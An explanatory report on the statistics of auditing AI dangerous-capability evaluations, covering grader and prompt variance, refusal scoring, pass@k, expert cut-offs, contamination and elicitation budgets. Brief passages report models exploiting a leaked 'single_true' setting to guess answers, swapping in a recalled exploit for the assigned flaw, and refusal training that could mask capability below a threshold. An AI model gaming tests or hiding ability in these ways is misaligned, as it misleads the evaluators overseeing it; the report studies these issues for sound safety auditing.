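Graders mattered most in Messing's study of AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe responses in areas such as hate speech and violent crime. He gave 36 of its prompts to four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, and had 141 responses after dropping three refusals. Three grader models then rated each response eight times under each of five wordings of the grading prompt.

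The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean score. Disagreement between graders about particular responses added 16.7%, and the interaction between grader and wording added 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category made up 20.8%. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Most of the responses were plainly safe, and the graders mainly disagreed about the 6% that were borderline. The three grader terms still made up 68 to 83% of the variance after Messing removed any one grader, so no single grader explains the result.

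In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small. Using three graders and three wordings cut the standard error on the safety benchmark by 49%, at nine times the cost of the basic design. The full set of five wordings, three graders and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the basic design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

Three graders are a small sample for estimating how much graders vary, and a different panel could give quite different percentages. The method also measures whether graders agree, not whether they are correct. Three graders with the same blind spot would all make the same mistake, and only human experts or questions with known answers would reveal it. MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes AILuminate, paid for the work, and the finding supports the benchmark's original design, which already used several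 graders.

An auditor should count the rating scale as part of the grader. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points or whether it included negative numbers, moved a text's score by about a tenth of the scale on average and put about 20% of texts into a different one of three categories. A detailed rubric didn't help. These were judgments about tone and opinion, so the figures may be too high for laboratory questions with a definite answer. But a grader that awards points from zero to some maximum, as in the hacking rubric of *FUSE*, also depends on a choice of scale.

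### The disagreement over prompts

Messing's safety study used fixed responses and varied only the instructions to the graders, so his 0.5% figure does not measure how much the wording of test questions matters.

His second study, which does bear on the wording of questions, used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no grader model. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the mean, while all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts.

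Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reach a much more worrying conclusion in *Brittlebench*. They altered questions from popular benchmarks by adding typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt or an assigned persona, or by paraphrasing, none of which should change the right answer. Average performance fell by as much as 21%. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models anyone can download) in 63% of cases. Prompt changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a given model answered correctly, and more than a quarter even in the commercial models.

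Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of this kind of instability on crude scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. The conventional method scored multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the listed options. With this method, the small model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a science test, depending on the template.

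The researchers next had another model read each full response and decide whether it matched the correct answer. The standard deviation for Gemma-2 fell from 28 points to half a point. Across the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings without a model grader.

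Much of the conflict arises because the two groups made different kinds of changes. Hua and colleagues mostly reworded instructions and altered answer formats. In Brittlebench, paraphrases also had little effect on most models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points on average from paraphrases, but 6.5 from the worst of the word-level changes. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, was an exception and lost 5.7 points from paraphrases. Brittlebench's default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error. That is a reasonable way to imitate careless users, but no competent evaluator would give a model a virology test with that many typos, so an auditor should leave such variants out of the assumption set.

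The two studies also measure different things. Brittlebench's "half of the variance" refers to single answers, and many of those changes cancel out when answers are averaged into a score. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, the variance of a single answer is 0.16. If half of that comes from prompts, and the changes are independent across questions, prompts alone give a 200-question test a standard error of only √(0.08/200), or 2 percentage points. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so the share of variance they attribute to prompts includes random variation between runs, and they call it an upper bound.

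Scoring may explain part of what remains. In Brittlebench, models must put the chosen letter inside an answer tag, and a program reads only that tag. A model that reaches the right answer but gets the format wrong would presumably get no credit. Messing excluded a fifth prompt from his MMLU study because it didn't ask for a letter, and many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

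The best test would be to regrade Brittlebench's stored responses with a model grader, check a sample by hand, and repeat each run several times. Losses that disappeared would be scoring errors, and the rest would be real failures to cope with the input. Some losses would surely remain, because on HumanEval, a programming test, models copied stray spaces from the prompt into their code, which then didn't run.

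Hua and colleagues' results are also less reassuring on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of hard graduate-level science questions, better grading raised the rank correlation for the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 of those questions, the verdict was the same across all 12 templates for just 52% of them, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Most of the models were small or are now old, and a stronger model might be more consistent. But the questions in dangerous-capability tests look more like GPQA than like the school science in ARC-Challenge.

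### The questions on the test and the ability behind them

An evaluator also has to decide whether the choice of questions counts as noise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all possible questions of that kind.

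The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The report uses statistical mixed models, which also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the first, they answered each question fairly consistently but found some questions much harder than others. On the second, they were less consistent on each question. Adding questions would help more with the first task, and adding runs would help more with the second.

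A capability threshold calls for generalized accuracy, because the concern is whether a model can help novices with faulty protocols in general, not just the 108 in ProtocolQA. However, the cut-off comes from experts who answered the same questions. Unusually hard questions would lower both the experts' scores and the model's, so an auditor with question-by-question results could compare the two directly and cancel some of the noise. It is uncertain how much would cancel. On GPQA Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard models found a question and how hard its writer had rated it.

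Small tests need even more care, because the usual formulas rely on having plenty of data. The UK AI Security Institute developed a hierarchical Bayesian model for them, which *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes as suitable even for fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The model is hierarchical because it groups questions into topics and topics into broader domains, and uses results from one group to inform the estimates for the others. It is Bayesian because it starts from a stated range of plausible abilities and updates that range with the data.

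The output is a probability for each possible level of ability, which suits a threshold decision better than a single score. Luettgau and colleagues use the example of a 25% cut-off. Hardly anyone would call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% dangerous. With a probability distribution, a developer can set a rule such as treating the model as above the cut-off if there is at least a 10% chance that it is.

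An auditor should also vary the method's own assumptions, including the starting range and the sharing of information between groups. Sharing pulls extreme results towards the average, which usually improves an overall score. But it would make a model with one dangerous skill among several harmless ones look less dangerous than it is, and that one skill may be all that matters for a threshold.

### Stable rankings and unstable scores

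A test may rank models reliably but be a poor measure of where any of them stands relative to a fixed threshold, so leaderboards can give a false sense of security. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) applied generalizability theory to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks to study agent leaderboards. It calculated reliability as the variance from real differences between the things being ranked, divided by that variance plus the error variance. A reliability of 1 would mean no error.

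On the nine benchmarks analysed individually, rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, had reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994. Reliabilities for rankings of the underlying models were lower, from 0.148 to 0.841, because some models did well in one harness and badly in another. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks used only two harnesses and none used more than three.

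For threshold decisions, the more important result concerns the scores themselves. If one harness adds eight points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but several models may cross the cut-off. Hardy and colleagues therefore define absolute reliability, which adds these common shifts to the error:

Φ = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + (σ²(t) + σ²(tm))/*T* + (σ²(h) + σ²(hm))/*H* + σ²(rest)/*TH*]

Here m stands for model, t for task and h for harness, and *T* and *H* are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. For rankings, the terms σ²(t) and σ²(h) drop out, along with the part of σ²(rest) that affects all models equally. Absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero however many tasks the researchers assumed.

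Low reliability is less of a problem for an auditor assessing a single model. Both kinds of reliability depend on how much the models differ, so a leaderboard of similar models gets a low value even when each score is fairly precise. To judge whether a model scores above 54%, an auditor needs the error in percentage points, which the variance formula gives directly.

### What may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests

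All these studies use ordinary benchmarks. Messing's safety benchmark is the closest to dangerous-capability testing, but its graders judge whether a response is harmful, which is a different skill from judging whether advice on a failed experiment is right. Brittlebench, *Flaw or Artifact?* and the NIST report mostly use questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and reasoning. The agent studies cover tasks such as programming, web browsing and customer service. The variance formula also applies to a virology test, but the percentages from these studies can't be assumed to hold for one.

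Prompts could matter more on dangerous-capability tests than on MMLU, because a reworded question about a pathogen might trigger a refusal where the original didn't. Graders could plausibly account for much of the variation in scores on free-text tests such as ProtocolQA. But they have less room to disagree about a laboratory problem with one agreed answer than about whether a refusal is adequate.

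Averaging scores over graders makes sense because careful graders are all trying to mark the same answer correctly. Averaging over prompts or harnesses makes sense when there is no reason to prefer one to another. But a capability threshold concerns what a model can do with good elicitation, so a prompt that lowers the model's score by ten points is a bad prompt. An auditor should therefore average over prompts that seem equally good and treat clear differences in prompt quality as differences in elicitation, like those in computing budgets and tools.

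A developer could measure these components for its own tests with a small experiment. For ProtocolQA, running 30 questions twice with each of three prompts would produce 180 model responses, and three graders marking every response would produce 540 marks. If the prompt and grader components were as large as those in the worked example, the standard error of Astra's refusal-adjusted score would rise from 4.8 to 6.9 points. Under a simple normal approximation, the chance that its underlying score is above the 54% cut-off would rise from about 4% to about 11%.

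## Scoring rules, refusals and expert cut-offs

An auditor can use stored answers to recompute scores under different choices, such as how to treat refusals, whether to credit the average attempt or the best of several, and where to put the expert cut-off. One of these choices changes a result in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### What to do with refusals

Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test. Its score can differ by 26.7 percentage points depending on how refusals are counted, enough to put it on either side of the 80% cut-off.

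One formula covers all of these rules. Let *s* be the share of all questions the model answered correctly, *r* the share it refused, and *q* the share of the refused questions it would have got right if it had answered them:

adjusted score = *s* + *q* × *r*

Counting refusals as wrong sets *q* to 0, and counting them as right sets it to 1. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. The auditor can also calculate how large *q* must be to change the result. Astra needed 49 correct answers to get above 80%. It had 38, so it needed 11 more from the 16 refused questions, or 69%. Guessing among the four options would have added only about 4 correct answers. Since Astra got 86% of the questions it did answer, reaching 69% seems likely, unless the refused questions are much harder.

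No value of *q* changes the result on the other High-level biology tests, so the refusal rule affects only whether Astra has two or three warnings.

Leaving refusals out can inflate the score of a model that answers only the questions it finds easy. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on questions about dangerous human pathogens, only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 with refusals left out. GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the questions and Opus 4 more than 90%, so Opus 4's score was based on less than a tenth of the test. An auditor can check for this inflation by looking at how models that answered every question did on the ones the other model refused. If they did worse on those than on the rest, the refused questions are harder and *q* should be lower.

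Some responses both refuse and answer, which makes refusals hard to count. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to recommend a tool for a dual-use purpose and then listed several correct ones. On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, yet the model still scored points. SecureBio's corrected score drops every run with a refusal statement, even if the model solved the task. A developer that counts refusals as correct could make the opposite mistake and credit the same answer twice, as a right answer and as a refusal. The auditor should check that no answer is counted in both groups.

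Counting refusals as correct makes a model more likely to be judged above the threshold, and this bias grows as safety training improves. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI notes that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large score increases to safety training. Counting refusals as wrong is the more dangerous error, because a developer could then get a model below the threshold by training it to refuse, while someone with a good jailbreak could still get the answers.

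Mixing the two rules can also produce a false trend. A chart in the GPT-5.6 system card showed GPT-5.4 far below its successors on the tacit knowledge test. OpenAI explained in the card that GPT-5.4's score left out the refusal adjustment, which would have raised it from 65% to 83.8%.

The best way to determine *q* is to give the refused questions to a helpful-only model. OpenAI reported scores for a helpful-only version of Astra on the Critical-level biology tests, but not on the High-level ones. This method is imperfect because the training that removes refusals may also change the model's ability. On one protein test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40.

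With refusals left out, Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test in SecureBio's evaluation and 60.2% by OpenAI's figures. The gap may arise because SecureBio tested a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from before the release, and probably used a somewhat different set-up. Chance is a less likely explanation, because SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 on this test had a margin of only 0.3 points over ten or more runs. The two organisations' scores for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were also close. OpenAI reported 55.5%, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% without OpenAI's Codex harness. All these scores are well above the 31% cut-off, so the differences don't affect the decision.

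Astra's virology score was the highest SecureBio had seen. But on World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, Astra scored 61.6%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. A developer that had picked World-Class Bio instead of the virology test would have reported a decline.

### The average attempt and the best attempt

Evaluators often let a model try the same task several times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

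pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. It would fall below a 25% cut-off if scored on single attempts, but above it if scored on whether any of ten attempts succeeds.

In practice *p* is unknown. An evaluator who has run a task *n* times with *c* successes can estimate pass@k as the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, include a success:

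pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. With one success in 20 runs, this formula gives a pass@10 of 50%, because half of all selections of ten runs include the successful one. Putting the 5% success rate into the first formula gives 40%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@10 on average. Both estimates are very rough because they depend on a single success.

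Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, published both kinds of score for Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long, multi-stage attacks, the model succeeded at least once on nine scenarios and had an average success rate of 59%. If Astra had had a 59% chance on every scenario, it would almost certainly have solved all ten within five tries at each. The remaining scenario must have been much harder for Astra than the rest, which the average doesn't show. The number of scenarios solved at least once is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the number of tries, which Irregular doesn't give. An auditor should ask for the number of successes and attempts on each task, which is enough to calculate either score.

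The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. On one of its cryptography challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, so a success cost about $224. Many criminals could afford that. Irregular accepts that the average success rate is more informative when a failed attempt would alert the defenders or close off the route.

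Pass@10 would overstate how much laboratory advice helps a novice. An attacker can run ten exploits and see which one works, but a novice with ten suggestions for rescuing a failed experiment has to try them at the bench. OpenAI mostly uses pass@1 for its High-level biology tests. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the smaller models it released after Astra, it scores the tacit knowledge test with cons@32 instead, which means the model answers each question 32 times and only its most common answer counts. A model that picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time will usually get full credit under that rule. The cut-off for this test also comes from the experts' most common answers, so the model and the experts are at least scored on the same basis.

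### How the cyber benchmarks give credit

ExploitGym and ExploitBench both test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, but their scoring rules are almost opposite.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 steps. The easiest is reaching the faulty code, and the last is running code of the attacker's choice. A program, not an AI judge, checks each step. For each of the 41 flaws, Lee and Brumley pool the steps the model completed across three attempts, while OpenAI pools five attempts. The model earns full credit for a flaw if any attempt ended in code execution. Otherwise, its credit is the number of different steps it completed divided by 16. The overall score is the average across the 41 flaws. Two attempts that complete different early steps can therefore earn more together than either would alone.

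Lee and Brumley's results for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, show how much the scoring rule matters. The model achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws (44%) in at least one of three attempts. On the typical flaw among those 18, it succeeded in two of the three attempts, so its average success rate per attempt was probably nearer 30%. Partial credit for the other 23 flaws would bring its score to at least 53%. Claude Opus 4.7 never achieved code execution, but it would still have scored between 12% and 31% under OpenAI's rule.

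Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, because if models get further through a task each year, that is a warning even if none of them finishes it. It is a poor fit for a threshold about working exploits, because it raises scores for abilities that fall short of producing one.

ExploitGym gives no partial credit. The model must steal a secret value from the target, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the flaw it was given. According to *ExploitGym* (2026), GPT-5.5 stole the value on 210 of 898 tasks, but only 120 of those counted. For Mythos Preview, 157 of 226 counted. The judging seems sound, as one of the two AI judges agreed with human experts on all 58 cases checked and the other agreed on 56.

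The rule makes sense for comparing models on the same flaw. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, though, so the rule makes the score too low for a threshold decision. Some of the excluded attacks are closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold than the ones that counted. In a few of them, the agent decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched the source code for another. Others may have used published exploits for old software, which is much less alarming. An auditor should report the count with and without the excluded attacks, and read a sample of them.

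OpenAI's card doesn't give a numerical cut-off for either benchmark, so no scoring rule can formally reverse the finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. But the rule affects how strong the evidence looks. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, Astra's 99.2% is the best of four attempts, so a reader who took it for an average would overestimate the model's reliability.

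### How uncertain an expert cut-off is

Three of the cut-offs for the High biology level represent the 80th percentile of expert scores, the score that 80% of experts fall below. OpenAI estimated this score from 12 experts on TroubleshootingBench and 19 on ProtocolQA. For the virology test, it used SecureBio's study of 36 experts, in which the 78th percentile was 30.8%, and rounded up.

A percentile from 12 people is very uncertain. Call the true 80th percentile of all relevant experts *x*. Each recruited expert has an 80% chance of scoring below *x*. The chance that all 12 do is 0.8¹², or about 7%, and the chance that six or fewer do is about 2%. In the other 91% of cases, *x* lies between the 7th-lowest score and the highest. The same calculation gives these intervals for the other tests:

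| Test | Experts | Interval for the 80th percentile | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 7th-lowest score to the highest | 91% |
| ProtocolQA | 19 | 13th-lowest score to the highest | 92% |
| Virology | 36 | 25th-lowest to 33rd-lowest score | 91% |

An auditor needs the individual scores to turn these ranks into percentages. If the 13th-lowest of the 19 experts on ProtocolQA scored below Astra's adjusted 45%, a fourth warning would be compatible with the data. On TroubleshootingBench, the warning would be in doubt only if the best of the 12 experts scored above Astra's 63%, or above 48% if refusals count as wrong.

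The intervals assume that the experts are a random sample of the right population, which is never quite true. They also don't account for noise in each expert's score. SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only a subset of the questions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every virologist had the same true ability of 22% and answered ten questions. Luck alone would put the 80th percentile of their scores at 30%. Noise spreads the scores out, which raises any percentile well above the middle. This makes the cut-off too high, so a model is more likely to be judged "below the threshold". The auditor can spot this from the number of questions each expert answered.

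None of this would prevent a warning on the virology test. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5, with 52%, had already outscored every expert who took it, and Astra did better still, so a cut-off at any expert percentile would give a warning. The choice of percentile does matter on ProtocolQA, where one could well argue for a lower cut-off, since a novice would presumably benefit from the advice of an average expert.

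Cut-offs also get separated from the tests they came from. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another developer's model, compares a score of 61% with an expert figure of 31%. OpenAI's virology cut-off is also 31%, but the Beam report's figure comes from SecureBio's human pathogen test, where it represents a score above the median expert, not the 80th percentile. For the virology test, the Beam report leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that have images, so an expert baseline from the full set doesn't apply to the remaining questions.

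A cut-off may have little effect on the final decision, as GPT-6 Sol shows. It scored 79.2% on the tacit knowledge test, half a question short of 80%, and 44.4% on ProtocolQA. It therefore had only two warnings out of four, but OpenAI treated it as High anyway. Luna also had two warnings. The Astra decision had left open whether two warnings were enough to treat a model as High. Evidently they were, at least for successors to models that OpenAI already rated High.

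### The cut-offs for Critical biology

For the four tests behind the finding that Astra isn't Critical in biology, OpenAI had no expert scores to use as a baseline.

| Test | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of virus shells | Rank correlation | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on the protein SHP2 | Share of variation explained | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 | 0.60 |
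| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | Composite score | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses and their hosts | Prediction error (lower is better) | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 | 9.40 |

In the first test, the model gets 5,000 variants of a virus shell with their measured packaging rates and must predict the rates for 1,100 more. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. The SHP2 test covers 411 mutations and provides results for about half of them. The coronavirus test involves three newly described bat viruses and the receptor proteins of 35 mammals. In the last test, the model receives daily genetic data from a 30-day experiment and predicts which mutations will appear next.

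For the virus shells, OpenAI set a preliminary cut-off based on "internal and external expert guidance". For the other three, which it describes as difficult to set, it drew on rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts. The evolution test also had a statistical baseline, built from the places where mutations recurred in other runs of the experiment. These cut-offs are opinions about how good a prediction would have to be before it mattered. Nobody has a better method yet, but an auditor should put a wide range around each cut-off.

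The uncertainty around a cut-off depends on how much the 14 experts disagreed, which OpenAI hasn't published. If a cut-off were their median answer, a 94% interval for the median of all such experts would run from the 4th-lowest answer to the 4th-highest. OpenAI also used its own judgment, so this interval would be only a rough guide.

The auditor can instead calculate how far each cut-off would have to move to give Astra a warning. The virus-shell cut-off would have to fall by 12%, the SHP2 cut-off by a third and the coronavirus cut-off by 40%, while the permitted error on the evolution test would have to rise by about a third. If one accepts the tests, the finding that Astra isn't Critical is therefore sensitive to the virus-shell cut-off and fairly robust to the others. OpenAI hasn't said whether a single warning would have changed its conclusion.

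On the virus-shell task, GPT-5.5 also scored 0.528, so four models in a row have scored within 0.006 of one another, although they differ a lot on other tasks. They may all lack the same skill, or the laboratory measurements may be too noisy for anyone to predict much better. If noise is the reason, a cut-off of 0.600 might be out of reach for any model and would push every decision towards "not Critical". Repeated measurements of the same variants would help to tell which explanation is right, because the agreement between them roughly limits how well any model can score. An auditor should ask for that agreement figure, and for a dated record showing that OpenAI fixed the cut-offs before it saw Astra's scores.

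### When the test itself is at fault

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it suspects that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated because newer models scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, a difference that might just be noise. Saturation doesn't make an existing warning false, because a model that passes an easy test has still passed it. But dropping the saturated tests would bias the results. If OpenAI drops both, Astra goes from three warnings out of four to one out of two, with no change in what it can do.

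The apparent plateau on TroubleshootingBench is worth checking first. Astra scored 48%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused about 15% of the questions, and its score rises to 57% when those are left out. Some of the plateau may therefore be due to refusals. Wrong or ambiguous answer keys could also keep scores this far below 100%, and an auditor would find them by having experts review the questions that every model misses.

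Contamination, where a model has seen the answers or something close to them in training, raises scores. It affects Astra's 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model saturated the benchmark, while the system card warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra was given a description of a 2023 flaw and failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to run its code. ExploitGym's rule would have rejected that attack.

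The usual check for contamination is to run a new test. On one that OpenAI built from 20 recent flaws, Astra scored 31.5%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 81.7% on the original. The drop doesn't measure contamination alone, because the original score includes partial credit and the best of five attempts, while the new one is a rate of successful exploits. The new score must also be an average over repeated attempts, because 31.5% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. The new flaws may be harder as well. To isolate contamination, an auditor would score both sets by the same rule and compare flaws of similar difficulty. The Critical decision doesn't depend on the inflated score, because in the expert-led tests Astra used flaws that nobody had reported.

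A leak inside the test environment can have the same effect as contamination. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has retired, the model chose among five candidate proteins without being told that exactly one of them worked. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred this from a setting whose name contained "single_true". With that clue, a random guess is right 20% of the time. The GPT-5.6 card scored this test by pass@4, which counts a success if any of four attempts is right. Four independent guesses would therefore succeed 59% of the time without any knowledge of biology, about twice the 30% cut-off.

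Astra scored 0.0%, so the leak can't have helped it, but that score is suspicious too. If a model only had to name the working protein, random guessing would have beaten every model in the two cards, including Astra, since none scored above 8%. Either credit required more than naming the protein, or the models gave answers in a form that could rarely earn credit. Comparing the scores with chance takes a minute and would have raised doubts about the test before anyone found the variable.

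Graders and question sets also change between models. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in browser engines. For GPT-5.6 Sol's card, OpenAI used the public grader, which it later found was bad at tracing an attack to the right source files. Even a perfect model would have lost points. For Astra, OpenAI added an AI agent that investigates the cause, so anyone who compares the two cards could mistake better grading for a more capable model.

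Changing the tasks can instead hide an improvement. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, a model has to rebuild published biological AI tools. The Astra card gives 83% for Astra's helpful-only version, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 69% on the same six tasks. But the GPT-5.6 card gives 85% for that model's helpful-only version, so a comparison of the two cards shows no improvement. An auditor should look for changes in the number of questions (OpenAI's virology test went from 350 to 322 between the two cards) and ask the developer to mark one model's stored answers under both the old and new versions of the test.

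## Elicitation effort: computing budget, time, tools and fine-tuning

A failed test shows only that the model failed with the instructions, tools and time it had, so a score is a lower bound on ability. OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra system card that better prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs and other harnesses could bring out more ability.

In symbols, let *S*(*e*) be the model's average score under set-up *e*. Then:

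highest *S*(*e*) among the set-ups tried ≤ highest *S*(*e*) among all possible set-ups

The right-hand side of the inequality is the model's ability, which nobody can measure directly. The inequality applies to true averages, but a measured score can exceed the true average by chance. If an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts and chance moves each score by about 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. An example protocol that METR published in 2024 avoids this by tuning the set-up on one group of tasks and scoring the model on another.

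### What an evaluator can vary

The tokens in the table below are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and they are the usual unit for its computing budget.

| What varies | Why it matters | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A vague request may not bring out a skill the model has | Any user |
| Harness | Tools and memory let the model check its work and recover from errors | Any user with some programming skill |
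| Tokens | Hard tasks need long stretches of work | Anyone who pays |
| Wall-clock time | A time limit can end a run that was going well | Anyone who waits |
| Number of attempts | One success may be enough for an attacker | Anyone who pays |
| Parallel agents | Several agents can explore different ideas at once | Anyone who pays |
| Fine-tuning | Further training can teach the format, tools or subject of a task | People with the weights or a fine-tuning service |
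| Helpful-only version | Refusals no longer hide what the model knows | People with the weights; a jailbreak is a partial substitute |

These choices interact. A larger token budget has no effect if the run reaches its time limit first, and a longer run helps little if the harness doesn't retain a record of what the model did earlier.

### How long Astra needed to break a browser

OpenAI's security experts tested whether Astra could attack well-defended software without help. They gave it a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. They then supervised only for safety and to check the results, and weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra worked in OpenAI's Codex harness, with web access and up to 64 subagents working in parallel.

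Astra first broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra gained higher privileges within 12 hours.

Astra's attack on the browser would have failed under a 24-hour limit and succeeded under a 36-hour limit, though a sceptic could fairly have dismissed that success because of the missing protections. The attack on the official release came after 41 hours in total, which could be as many as 2,600 agent-hours if all 64 subagents ran throughout. OpenAI doesn't report how many did, how many tokens they used or whether other attempts failed. The 12 hours spent on the official release also don't show how long Astra would need from scratch, because it started with a working attack on a similar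 build.

Irregular got a more mixed result. Its FrontierCyber test measures how well models find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category.

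Both results could easily be right. OpenAI and Irregular may have used different targets, and "fully hardened" may be a stricter description than "hardened". Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed access. The system card doesn't say how long Irregular let Astra work on each challenge. If the limit was a few hours, the failures are compatible with a model that needs 41 hours.

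A success is stronger evidence than a failure under a smaller or unknown budget. Still, Irregular's finding is some evidence that Astra can't compromise the "many" hardened systems in the first condition of the Critical threshold. The evidence from the Elite challenges, at least, is weak, because a model that could solve 35% of all such challenges would still fail seven out of seven about 5% of the time.

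The second condition, an end-to-end attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal, fits the experts' test better, because they gave Astra a goal and no guidance. But a strict reader could object that people noticed the missing protections and told Astra to try again, and that breaking into one machine in a laboratory is only part of a cyberattack. Someone would have to run Astra on Irregular's hardened targets with 41 hours and 64 subagents to find out whether the results disagree because of the targets or the effort.

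### Plotting score against budget

A curve of success rate against token budget can show whether a larger budget would have changed the result, which a single score can't. The method that takes the least compute is to run every attempt up to the largest budget available and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The curve's height at budget *b* is the share of attempts that had succeeded by *b*. Budgets go on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the budget by ten.

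McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) drew curves like this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a run filled the model's working memory, the harness replaced earlier work with a summary. The model could submit answers repeatedly, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct.

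The third column below gives the average gain between the largest budget evaluators typically use and the largest one in the study. Because those ranges differ so much, the last column converts each gain to points per tenfold increase in budget, assuming that every tenfold increase within a range adds the same number of points.

| Benchmark | Budget, in tokens | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
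|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

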